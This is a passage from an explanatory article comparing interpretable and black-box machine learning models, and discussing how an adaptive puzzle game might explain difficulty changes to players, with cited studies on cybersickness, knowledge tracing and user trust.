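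Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that on tabular data with well-prepared features, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. One of her examples is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had about the same error rates as COMPAS.

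COMPAS is a weak baseline because experts designed it by hand. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes, and an additive model that Rudin helped build won a prize.

Rudin also argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss the main benefit of a readable model. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any one version of the data. Much larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. Similarly, a developer who reads the puzzle game's tree and finds no question about input delay can add that feature, and no benchmark would measure the improvement. But this argument relies on Rudin's own projects, not a controlled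 comparison, and teams with black boxes also find mistakes. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to discover that their newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

Older evidence supports the same conclusion. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. "Predictive power" could mean the reduction in error compared with always guessing the most common outcome. In the puzzle game, always guessing "not too hard" is wrong 40% of the time. If the best model reduces that to 20%, a simple model with 90% of the improvement is wrong 22% of the time.

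### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin offers a technical reason why accurate simple models might be common. For any dataset, many different models may predict almost equally well. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, and $f^*$ is the best model anyone has found, the set is

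$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the extra error a team will tolerate.

The argument starts with finite data, which can't single out one best model. A model that is right on 80% of 1,200 test rounds has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so many other models could fall within that margin. If those models make varied predictions, some of them are probably close to a simpler function, which is then accurate enough to belong to the set as well. Rudin points out that forests, neural networks and other methods often perform alike on the same data, despite their very different forms. In an extreme example, the puzzle game's three-tree forest can be replaced by a two-question tree that makes the same decision for every player.

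As Rudin says herself, this argument is about what is likely. It can fail if the true pattern is complicated. If a level were too hard only when an odd number of ten conditions held, any accurate decision tree would need 1,024 leaves, and a model that used nine of the conditions would do no better than guessing. Patterns in real players' behavior are rarely this extreme, but an outcome that depends on hundreds of small effects causes a milder version of the same problem.

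More data can also shrink the set. A studio with 1,200 rated rounds can't tell a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 81% of the time, but a studio with millions of rounds can. The studio with more data therefore has fewer models to choose from if $\varepsilon$ is the range of differences too small to detect, but extra data matter much less if $\varepsilon$ is a loss the studio is willing to accept.

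A simple model may exist and still be hard to find. CART never goes back to change an earlier question, so it can miss a better tree of the same size. Rudin's alternative is to search for the model that minimises

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the software adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Searching for the best list of rules takes far too long in the worst case, but for the Broward County data, software that rules out whole groups of candidates at once found the best list in under a minute.

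Even when the argument succeeds, it doesn't determine which model to use. Two models that are each right about 80% of players can disagree about as many as 40% of them, because they may be wrong about different players. Rudin sees this as an advantage, since experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. But their choice may then affect whether a particular player gets an easier level and what reason the game displays.

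### Additive models

The strongest interpretable rivals to black boxes are additive models, like the one in Selbæk and Hammer's test. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the sum of the features' curves gives the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + g_1(\text{failures}) + g_2(\text{idle time}) + g_3(\text{delay}).$$

In the puzzle game, suppose the starting value $\beta_0$ is −0.85. The curves add 1.4 for four failures and 0.5 for 25 seconds of idle time. In case A, the delay is 40 milliseconds, which adds 0.1. The total is 1.15, a probability of 0.76, so the game makes the level easier. In case B, the delay is 200 milliseconds, which subtracts 0.9. The total is 0.15, a probability of 0.54, so the game doesn't make the level easier. Each total is the sum of only four numbers, and a designer can look at the curves to see how the model works for every other player.

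The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the best-known modern version. *TruVR* (Kundu, Islam and colleagues, 2022) describes how it learns. The software fits a small tree to one feature, adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve, moves to the next feature, and repeats the cycle many times. Ordinary boosted trees mix several features in each tree, so nobody can separate the features' effects. In an EBM, all the trees for one feature add up to a single curve, however many there are.

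A purely additive model can't represent interactions between features. In the Bayesian network from the previous section, a slow connection lowers by 1.8 the log-odds that the level is too hard if the player has failed repeatedly, but by only 0.3 otherwise. An additive model has to use the same number in both cases. An EBM can include a few terms for pairs of features, each of which a designer can view as a coloured grid. Each extra grid makes the model more accurate but a little harder to read.

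### Sixteen interpretable methods compared

Billa and colleagues ran the largest comparison of interpretable methods so far, on 216 real datasets. They tested nine methods for predicting a quantity and seven for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with four methods in both groups. To keep the models readable, they limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six questions.

There was a clear ranking for predicting quantities. EBMs came first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), a neural version of the additive model, and a regression that uses powers and products of the features. Decision trees, nearest neighbours and plain linear models came last. The difference in scores between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant. Symbolic regression did best on small datasets and fell behind as they grew, apparently because its bias towards short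 formulas kept it from using the extra detail. That would be a disadvantage in a game with millions of logged rounds.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers found no stable ranking. EBMs had a slight lead, a simple probabilistic method called naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped. The researchers then tried to use properties of a dataset, such as its size and balance, to predict which of two methods would do better. This worked for numeric outcomes but hardly at all for yes-or-no outcomes. A studio that wants to predict how many more rounds someone will play could sensibly start with an EBM. To predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a level is too hard, it has to try several methods and compare them.

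Billa and colleagues also tested the methods on data that differed from the training data. For example, they changed the proportion of positive cases by up to a factor of two. When the methods predicted quantities, decision trees and the regression with powers and products fell in the rankings, while EBMs stayed near the top. A live game's data changes in this way whenever its developers release new levels or it attracts a new audience.

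Software that searches for the best small tree produced much smaller trees than the ordinary procedure, and they were almost as accurate, but training took about a hundred times as long. The researchers allowed at most 300 seconds of final training per model, so a game that retrains its model once a week could easily use this method. It might be too slow for a system that updates its model continuously.

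### The gap to black boxes

Billa and colleagues tested no black-box models, so their study can't measure how much accuracy interpretable models give up. They cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They describe it as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. EBMs were among the models that best combined accuracy and readability. The readability scores are less reliable, because they ranked decision trees low even though these are usually considered easy to read. Selbæk and Hammer also found a small gap, with AUCs of 0.917 and 0.900.

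Black boxes for tabular data have improved since most of this debate took place. *TabArena* (2025) benchmarked 16 models on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates, with about 25 million runs in total. It found that recent neural networks, and pretrained models on small datasets, matched or outperformed boosted trees, which had been the leading method for years.

A pretrained tabular model is a neural network already trained on many other tables. It takes a studio's labelled rows and a new player's row, and makes a prediction without further training. This is convenient, but it gives a designer no tree or curve to read. According to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), the benchmark now covers recent pretrained models, such as TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, alongside EBMs, random forests and logistic regression. The benchmark uses the same data splits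 for all of them, so matching older boosted trees is no longer enough to show that additive models give up little accuracy.

These benchmarks assume that every row comes independently from the same population. Game logs violate that assumption because one player contributes many rows and the game's adaptations change later rows. A small accuracy lead on a benchmark may therefore disappear or grow in a live product.

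Interpretable models also need features that people understand, which could carry its own cost. Rossberg and colleagues tested this on two datasets, one about phone customers who leave their provider and one about telling smokers from non-smokers. Volunteers rated how well they understood each feature. The researchers then trained models on either the five most predictive features or the five most understandable of the top ten. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each of the two outcomes:

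| Data and model | Most predictive features | More understandable features |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, decision tree | 74.6% | 73.1% |
| Customers, random forest | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Smokers, decision tree | 76.1% | 75.6% |
| Smokers, random forest | 75.7% | 75.5% |

The largest loss of accuracy was 1.5 percentage points, and the tree and the forest were within half a point of each other when they used the most predictive features. However, a forest can gain little from only five features, so its advantage might be larger with fifty. The ratings are also rough, because each feature received only about 14 and the raters were not necessarily the intended users.

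### Cybersickness: who is in the test set

Predictions about users need a stricter test than most benchmarks use. For example, virtual reality can cause cybersickness, which includes nausea, dizziness and eye strain. A headset designed to predict these symptoms will mostly be used by people it has no data on, so a realistic test uses participants who were not in the model's training data.

Kundu and colleagues instead divided their data by sample, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. Their EBM detected cybersickness with 99.75% accuracy from body signals such as heart rate, and with 94.10% accuracy from game data. The body-signal data contained 14,775 samples from only 31 people. If the researchers assigned samples at random, about 91% of the test samples had a neighbour in the training data, recorded from the same person moments apart. Many features were averages or extremes over three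 seconds, so neighbouring samples also shared some measurements. The model could therefore do very well by recognising a person's current state, which it could not do with a new user.

Splitting by sample also distorts the comparison between simple and complex models. Kundu and colleagues' decision tree scored only 75.42% on the body signals, far below the EBM, but some of that gap may come from the EBM memorising individuals rather than predicting cybersickness better. The tree was three questions deep and had little room to do this, while the EBM's detailed curves had much more.

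For *Prediction and Analysis of Cybersickness in VR Games Using Symbolic Machine Learning*, Da Silva, Porcino and colleagues (2026) recruited 17 people to play a racing game or a flying game, but had to discard the data from three. They first divided 4,717 samples into ten parts and tested the models on each part in turn. Random forests scored between 99.5% and 99.8%, and a single decision tree always scored within one percentage point of them.

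The best forest reached an AUC of 0.95 for the flying game and 0.71 for the racing game, while the best trees reached 0.85 and 0.66. The paper describes both leaving out one participant at a time and a 70/30 split, and it is unclear which produced these figures. The forests and trees also used different features. For the flying game, the best forest used heart, skin and movement signals and the best tree used none of them, so the difference of 0.10 can't be attributed to the type of model alone.

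*Personalized Bayesian Networks for Cybersickness Prediction in Virtual Reality* (Wu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used data from 32 people who walked through virtual mazes, and tested each network only on people whose data it had not been trained on. The networks predicted an exact score on a seven-point scale, which is harder than predicting yes or no. A network without personal information was right 68.51% of the time. Adding age, gender and experience of virtual reality raised this to 82.53%, with 92.85% of predictions within one point of the correct score.

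| Study | Model | Result | Division of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues | Additive model | 99.75% and 94.10% accuracy | By sample |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Random forest | 99.5% to 99.8% accuracy | By sample |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Random forest | AUC of 0.95 and 0.71 | Unclear |
| Wu and colleagues | Bayesian network | 82.53% accuracy on seven levels | By participant |

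The Bayesian network's accuracy figure is the lowest of the three and the most believable. None of these studies tested all three kinds of model on the same unseen people, so we can't tell which kind predicts best. The studies suggest that the choice of features matters more than the choice of model. Adding three facts about each person raised the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' network by 14 percentage points, far more than the usual gap between an additive model and a black box.

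Extra features can make a network less readable, though, because its probability tables grow quickly. A seven-level score with three parents of ten values each needs a table of 7 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 7,000 entries. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid such large tables by using a random forest of 200 trees to combine the three personal facts into one susceptibility score. Accuracy fell to 77.32%, and part of the network depended on an unreadable model.

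### Mood from phone data

*Bayesian Networks for Mood Prediction Using Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessments* (Rebolledo, Eiben and Bartz-Beielstein, 2021) directly compares a Bayesian network with a random forest. It used records from 27 students who rated their mood from 1 to 10 several times a day for six weeks. Their phones logged calls, messages, app use, screen time and movement. The researchers predicted each student's average mood for each day, first with a separate model for every student and then with one model for all of them.

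| Mean squared error | Bayesian network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| One model for all students | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The separate networks' squared error was about 20% higher than the forests', but the difference in mood points is small. The typical error, taken as the square root, was 0.69 points for the networks and 0.62 for the forests on the ten-point scale. The networks were also faster to build, and they could be used to answer questions such as how likely a good mood was on a day with a lot of screen time.

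Rebolledo and colleagues conclude that the network loses no accuracy. Each student contributed only 26 to 40 days of data, which is too little to establish that, because a small real difference could easily go undetected. The models may also have been close because phone use contains little information about mood, which would leave a black-box model with nothing extra to use. When the researchers left out the students' identities, the network for all students detected no useful link between mood and the other variables.

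### What a student knows

Tutoring software has the longest-running contest between readable and opaque models of users. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s, is a small Bayesian network repeated after every answer. For each skill it has four numbers: the probability that a student already knows it, the chance $t$ of learning it at each step, the chance $s$ of a slip (a wrong answer despite knowing it) and the chance $g$ of a lucky guess. If the current probability of knowing the skill is $k$, a correct answer changes it to

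$$k' = \frac{k(1-s)}{k(1-s) + (1-k)g},$$

and the chance of learning then raises it to $k' + (1-k')t$.

Suppose a student has a 0.4 probability of knowing a skill ($k = 0.4$), and the probabilities of a slip, a lucky guess and learning the skill after each answer are $s = 0.1$, $g = 0.2$ and $t = 0.15$. A correct answer raises the probability that the student knows the skill to 0.75, and adding the chance of learning raises it to 0.79. A second correct answer, with the same adjustment for learning, brings it to just over 0.95, a common threshold for moving on to the next skill. A wrong first answer would have lowered it to 0.22 after that adjustment. A teacher can check each step and dispute any of the four starting values.

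In 2015 Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing, which feeds a student's whole sequence of exercises and answers to a neural network. The network summarises the sequence in a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. On records from the ASSISTments tutoring system, the team reported an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.67 for the Bayesian method.

Much of the neural network's advantage over the Bayesian model did not last. Other researchers found duplicated records in the ASSISTments data, which had inflated the network's score. In *How Deep Is Knowledge Tracing?* (2016), Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer identified four things the network could use that the standard Bayesian model ignores: the greater relevance of recent answers, the order in which exercises on different skills are mixed, similarities between skills, and differences in ability between students. The standard model assumes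 that students never forget, treats each skill separately and uses the same parameters for everyone. When the researchers added forgetting, ability and a way of grouping exercises into skills, the Bayesian model did as well as the neural network.

This supports Rudin's view that an interpretable model can often capture a pattern once somebody has identified it. But the extended model has more parts to understand, and people had to work out what was missing. The neural network learned the same regularities without anyone specifying them.

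Later studies have not found one method that is always the most accurate. In 2020 Gervet and colleagues compared methods on nine datasets. Logistic regression with well-chosen features did best on datasets of moderate size, while deep knowledge tracing did best on large ones and where exact timing mattered. Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that many newer neural networks improved very little on the original one, and that some published gains came from faulty tests that revealed the answers. A neural network may therefore improve accuracy for a large tutoring company, but probably not for a small one.

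### Why raw data widen the gap

Almost everything above concerns data that someone has already turned into meaningful features. Suppose two players each fail a level four times, one always at the same jump and the other getting further on each attempt. They look identical in a table that records only the number of failures. A neural network that reads the full sequence of moves can distinguish them, and so can a decision tree if a designer thinks to add "furthest point reached" as a feature. The accuracy gap between readable and opaque models often comes from features that nobody thought to add.

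Longer records contain more of these missing features. Twenty possible actions can form about $10^{65}$ different sequences of 50 actions, and no designer can list the ones that matter. Social feeds have this problem because they rank posts using long histories of behaviour. Text is similar, because the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours. A table of word counts can't distinguish "too hard, not boring" from "too boring, not hard".

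Images are harder still for interpretable models, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a major advantage here, and that a model using only a few pixels would make no sense. She and her colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on, but harder to train. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the network still computes similarity from internal values that nobody can interpret.

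Many products could combine the two approaches. In a virtual reality headset, for instance, a neural network could estimate the amount of motion in the scene, and an additive model could use that estimate along with heart rate and time in the headset. A designer could then see how the motion estimate affects the prediction, but not how the network produced the estimate.

### What one percentage point costs

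Small differences in accuracy add up in large products. If a game makes a million adaptations a day, a model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 10,000 more errors a day, or about 3.7 million a year. No single player would notice the difference, but the company might see fewer people keep playing.

Two models with the same accuracy can do different amounts of harm, because some kinds of error are worse than others. The judgement behind the 0.65 threshold implies that 10,000 extra missed easings do about half as much harm as 10,000 extra unnecessary ones.

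A readable model can also recover the accuracy it gives up. Suppose 5% of the million daily adaptations involve players on slow connections, and the game gets a fifth of those wrong because it ignores input delay. That adds another 10,000 errors a day. If a developer finds and fixes this fault by reading the model, but would have missed it in a black box, the two models end up with the same number of errors. This requires someone to read the model, so a studio that never does loses accuracy and gains nothing from interpretability.

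A large studio can measure the gap directly. Detecting a difference of one percentage point when accuracy is around 80% takes roughly 26,000 independent test cases for each model. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. A game studio could adopt the same rule voluntarily by training an additive model on the same log as its black box, then testing both on players whose data was not used to build either model. It should also compare the models separately for small groups, such as players on slow connections.

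## Explaining an adaptation to the user it affects

After choosing a model, a studio still has to decide what to tell the player. The player in case B has failed four times on a slow connection and sees that the level hasn't changed. They will never look at a tree or a probability table, and will probably read an on-screen message for only a second or two. That message is hard to write because it has to describe the model accurately without confusing the player, and players may like a message that is false.

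### What a message has to connect

A well-grounded message connects four things: evidence the player recognises, a quantity the model used, the rule that turned the model's output into an adaptation, and something the player can do. In case B, the player has noticed that the game reacts late to each touch. The model represents this lag as an input delay of 200 milliseconds. The delay lowers the forest's estimate from 0.8 to 0.6, below the 0.65 threshold for making a level easier. The player may be able to switch to a better connection. A short message can convey most of this: "We haven't made this level easier because your connection is slow. Try moving closer to your router."

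Any of these links can break. The player may not understand the evidence, even when its name is an ordinary word. Rossberg and colleagues measured this with a questionnaire in which people rate eight or nine statements about each feature, including how well they understand it and how it relates to the outcome. The ratings were combined into a score from 1 (clearest) to 5 (least clear). A phone customer's type of contract scored 1.70 and a patient's age 1.88. The least clear features in the two datasets were "partner", at 2.88, and "hearing (left)", at 3.38. These words are familiar, but people may not have known what the recorded values stood for. "Idle time: 25" could puzzle a player for the same reason.

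Software that writes explanations can make clear features confusing. For one customer, Rossberg and colleagues' program listed having a two-year contract as a reason to expect the customer to stay and not having a month-to-month contract as a reason to expect them to leave, although nobody with a two-year contract has a month-to-month one. The model stored each type of contract as a separate yes-or-no feature, and the program reported each feature's attribution separately. Another explanation gave a customer's tenure as 6,487.79 with no unit, which would be about 540 years if the unit were months.

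The message may also mention something the model never used. The puzzle game records only failures and pauses, so "You seemed frustrated" is a guess, and the player may have put the phone down to answer the door. It is safer to mention the pause and let the player say what it meant.

A message can cite a feature the system used and still give users the wrong idea of the rule behind the adaptation. If Electronic Arts had told players "We made this easier because it's your fifth try," it would have cited a feature its server used, but most players would have taken the change as sympathy rather than an attempt to keep them playing.

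Finally, an explanation may give the player nothing to act on. If a game sets difficulty by age group, telling players so is honest, but they can't do anything about it. Sometimes the most useful action to offer is a correction, such as an "I was away from my phone" button that would let the game discard the idle time.

### Why, why not, and what would have changed it

A player can ask why something happened, why something else didn't happen, or what would have had to be different. The last question calls for a counterfactual explanation. The three-tree forest is small enough to check an answer to each by changing one input and recalculating:

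| Case | Message | Check against the forest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, why | "You've failed four times and your connection is fine, so we made this easier." | Three failures: 0.63. Slow connection: 0.60. | Correct |
| A, why | "You've failed four times and paused for a while, so we made this easier." | No pause: 0.67. | Misleading |
| B, why not | "We didn't make this easier because your connection is slow." | Fast connection: 0.80. | Correct |
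| B, counterfactual | "If you fail once more, we'll make this easier." | Five failures: 0.60. | False |
| B, counterfactual | "With four failures on a faster connection, you'd have had an easier level." | Fast connection: 0.80. | Correct |

Software based on attributions would be most likely to produce the misleading message, because idle time received at least as much credit as delay in the attributions for case A. A developer can avoid this mistake by testing whether removing each reason in a message changes the decision.

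The correct counterfactual needs careful wording too. It changes the delay but keeps the four failures, and a faster connection might have prevented some of them. If the player had then failed only twice, the forest would have predicted 0.43 and the game would have left the level unchanged. So "On a faster connection, you'd have had an easier level" could be false for this player even though it describes the model correctly. The game can avoid this problem by making a promise about the future instead, such as "If your connection improves and you still can't pass, we'll make this easier." This holds for anyone with at least four failures, as long as nobody retrains the forest in the meantime.

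The why-not message also doesn't say that the connection caused the failures. The forest can't support that claim. The Bayesian network comes closer to supporting it, but still gives a good chance that the level is too hard, so it justifies saying only "Your connection may be part of the problem."

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami tested how well people understood a system after seeing explanations that answered different questions about it. More than 200 people saw examples of the system's behaviour, and some also saw explanations. In one version, the system inferred from body temperature, heart rate and pace whether someone was exercising. Explanations of why the system had reached a conclusion led to better understanding and stronger trust. Explanations of why it had not reached a different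 one led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately.

One possible reason is that a why-not answer describes a path the system didn't take, so the reader has to work out the actual path separately. In case B, however, nothing has changed on the screen, so the player is likely to ask "why not?" The message can reduce the difficulty by including what the game did as well as what it didn't do.

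### Whether people can follow a model and catch its mistakes

An explanation can help people understand a system better, trust it more or make better decisions with it, but improving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations tended to make people feel that they understood a model. The effects were mixed for trust and for tested understanding, which researchers measured by, for example, asking people to predict the model's output.

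*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that people can understand a model better without making better decisions. In four experiments, 3,800 people in the United States estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one with eight. Some could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predictions. The models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the models.

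People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so in Lipton's terms it was easier to simulate. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people shown the eight-feature model without weights followed theirs. In the first experiment, they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this didn't affect their estimates. On average, participants would have done better to copy the model than to adjust its predictions.

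The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model badly overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights had the information to spot this, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. This happened again when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American ones, and again in the fourth experiment.

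Two changes removed the disadvantage. In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw any model, and those who then saw the weights did no worse than the others. In the fourth, a message shown to some participants, pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, had the same effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights had given people so many numbers that they didn't notice the apartment was unusual. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight weights had the most information and made the worst estimates of ordinary apartments.

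Case B resembles the apartment with three bathrooms because most of its inputs look ordinary and one is unusual. A player could miss the slow connection on a screen listing every feature and its weight, while the message "your connection is unusually slow" points it out. The comparison is loose, since the participants were pricing property and a player isn't estimating anything. It applies more directly to a designer reviewing the game's decisions.

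### Rules or weights

A studio could explain the same decision as a rule ("four failures and a fast connection") or as weights ("failures count for an easier level, and a slow connection counts against it"). In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared these two kinds of explanation. They trained neural networks to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six measurements for each. They then approximated each network with a small decision tree or a short list of weights.

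The 340 participants saw the tree, the weights or a mixture of both. In 40 trials, each person predicted the network's answer for a new wine or mushroom. In another 40, they tried to reverse the answer by changing one measurement. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others, which tested what people remembered. The largest differences were:

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
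| Predict the answer for mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the answer for wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the answer for wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Rules worked well while people could see them, but when people had to rely on memory, their prediction accuracy fell to 63.9% on both datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. A game might therefore do best to show a rule at the moment it applies, and to use weights for advice that players need to remember later. The choice also depends on the data. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that trees suited the mushroom data because the relationships between the mushrooms' features and edibility were less linear.

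Reversing an answer was harder than predicting one. In an earlier study for the same paper, 24 students thought aloud while they worked, and some said they repeated a change from a previous trial whether or not it suited the new one. The researchers' simulations of participants suggest that the tree also caused difficulty because it only approximated the network. Moving a measurement just past one of the tree's thresholds might not change the network's answer. A game can avoid both problems by computing the counterfactual from the deployed model and telling the player the result.

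Another 300 people never took part because they failed a short check of whether they understood the explanations, so the results describe roughly the better-performing half of those who tried. A game can't exclude the other half, which is a good reason to keep its messages much simpler than a tree or a table of weights.

### Whether people use good advice

In their experiment on predicting students' grades, Burkart and colleagues also measured how far a model's advice changed people's minds. The weight of advice is 0 if someone ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its prediction. Errors are in points on a 20-point scale:

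| Advice from | Model's error | Weight of advice | Participants' final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4.64 | 0.59 | 5.12 |
| Random forest, no explanation | 2.90 | 0.42 | 4.51 |
| Random forest, reasons for this student | 2.90 | 0.56 | 3.70 |
| Random forest, three example students | 2.90 | 0.55 | 3.93 |

The paper's main finding, that people followed the regression no more than the forest, holds only for forests with an explanation. People gave the unexplained forest significantly less weight than the regression, even though the forest's advice was much better.

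Giving the reasons for the forest's prediction made people use it more, and their final error fell from 4.51 to 3.70. The improvement with three example students was not statistically significant. Each group had only 20 people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The explanations helped partly because the forest's predictions were good enough to be worth following. If they had been poor, relying on them more would have made people's own predictions worse.

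Asking participants for their opinions would not have revealed any of this, because all four groups rated the usefulness of the explanations between 5.35 and 5.55 out of 7, with no significant difference.

Most adaptations give players no decision to make, because the game changes the level automatically. A studio could instead ask, "This level looks too hard for you at the moment. Would you like an easier version?" It could then measure decisions directly by checking whether players who were really stuck accepted and whether those with a slow connection declined. It would need other evidence of who was stuck, such as ratings the model hadn't seen. Otherwise, it would only be measuring whether players agreed with the model.

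### What people like to hear

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analyses ratings from 206 people, who each scored 30 counterfactual explanations on overall satisfaction and seven specific qualities. The best predictors of satisfaction were feasibility, meaning that someone could make the suggested change, and trust, meaning a belief that the change would produce the promised result. Completeness also helped predict satisfaction. Complexity was largely unrelated to the other qualities, so a longer explanation didn't necessarily please people less.

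By this standard, "try a faster connection" is a good suggestion for a player at home but a poor one for a player on a train. Players will also stop believing the suggestion if they switch networks, fail again and see no change, so a studio has a practical reason to check its counterfactuals against the model.

However, these ratings are opinions, and the study didn't test whether participants understood the explanations or could use them. Each participant gave all eight ratings, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it generously on everything. One underlying factor accounted for 40.5% of the variation in the seven qualities, which is consistent with this. Rating patterns also varied with medical background and experience of machine learning, so ratings from a studio's staff may be a poor guide to what players think.

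Domnich and colleagues cite two experiments in which counterfactual explanations affected people's attitudes and understanding differently. Van der Waa and colleagues found that the explanations raised satisfaction and trust but didn't significantly improve people's predictions of what the system would do. Wang and Yin found that they improved people's predictions without reliably increasing trust. A studio that measures only attitudes or only understanding could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

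A message can easily improve people's opinions of a game without informing them. In Denisova and Cairns (2015), *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, players felt more immersed when they believed that a game had an adaptive AI, although it had none. Kerr (2015), in the trade publication *Game Developer*, reports that 21 people played two rounds. According to GameSkinny, a site for game fans, they played the survival game *Don't Starve*, and the supposedly adaptive round came second. Some players found that round harder and others easier and more helpful, but none thought the two were equally difficult. Practice may explain part of this, because everyone had already played one round.

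Later studies report similar effects. Denisova and Cairns (2019), in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*, note that merely telling players that a game adapts can improve their experience. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which everyone solved word puzzles of the same difficulty without help from an AI. People who believed an AI was adapting the task to them still expected to do better, and they kept this belief after finishing.

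Suppose the puzzle game adds the message "We made this easier because you failed four times" and satisfaction rises. The reason itself might have helped, or players might like the idea that the game responds to them. To find out, the studio could give some players the true reason and others a vague line of the same length, such as "This level adapts to you". It could then ask both groups what the game would do after four failures on a slow connection. If the groups are equally satisfied but only the first can answer, the reason improved understanding but did not cause the rise in satisfaction.

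### When to tell a player

Most games that help struggling players do it without telling them. Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues (2011) explain in *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play* that traditional ways of balancing players of different skill can be too obvious and can change the nature of the game. They tested subtler aiming help, such as targets that pull the cursor towards them.

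*Assistance in Games* (Lusty, 2026), a student dissertation, compared no assistance, invisible assistance and visible assistance in a 3D platform game. Invisible assistance consistently improved players' experience and their view of their own skill, and it preserved their sense of challenge and autonomy. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single student playtest. The result also shows a drawback of hidden help, since players who think better of their own skill may be taking credit for what the software did.

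Users may misread an adaptation that isn't explained. A player who notices that a level has become easier may conclude that the game has given up on them. The effect could be worse in an educational game, where a child who gets simpler sums after two mistakes may take them as proof of being bad at maths. An explanation doesn't automatically help, because "We made this easier because you kept failing" also implies that the child is bad at maths. "Let's practise this step before the next one" gives the child a purpose for the change, provided that the program chose the easier sums to give practice in that step.

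Nobody yet has good evidence on which approach works best. *Transparent and Adaptive Gaming*, Murphy and Bourazeri's review of the field, found that combining difficulty adjustment with explanation "remains largely unexplored". It also warns that hidden adjustment can frustrate players and make a game seem less fair. That concern is strongest in competitive games, where help for one player affects everyone else.

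Many players may not want an explanation. *Are Explanations Always Important?* describes interviews with 21 people about everyday software that adapts to its users. They could often understand the software without explanations, and they tended to feel that reading one wasn't worth the effort. A message before every round would therefore annoy many players, even if it were completely accurate.

A reasonable policy is to interrupt the player only when they can act immediately. In case B, the game should show the connection warning straight away, because the player may waste several more attempts without it. In case A, the player doesn't urgently need the reason, so the game could put a small "Why was this easier?" link on the results screen. Players who care can open it, and the others stay immersed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest that decision aids hide a model's workings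 until someone asks to see them.

### Players who use the explanation against the game

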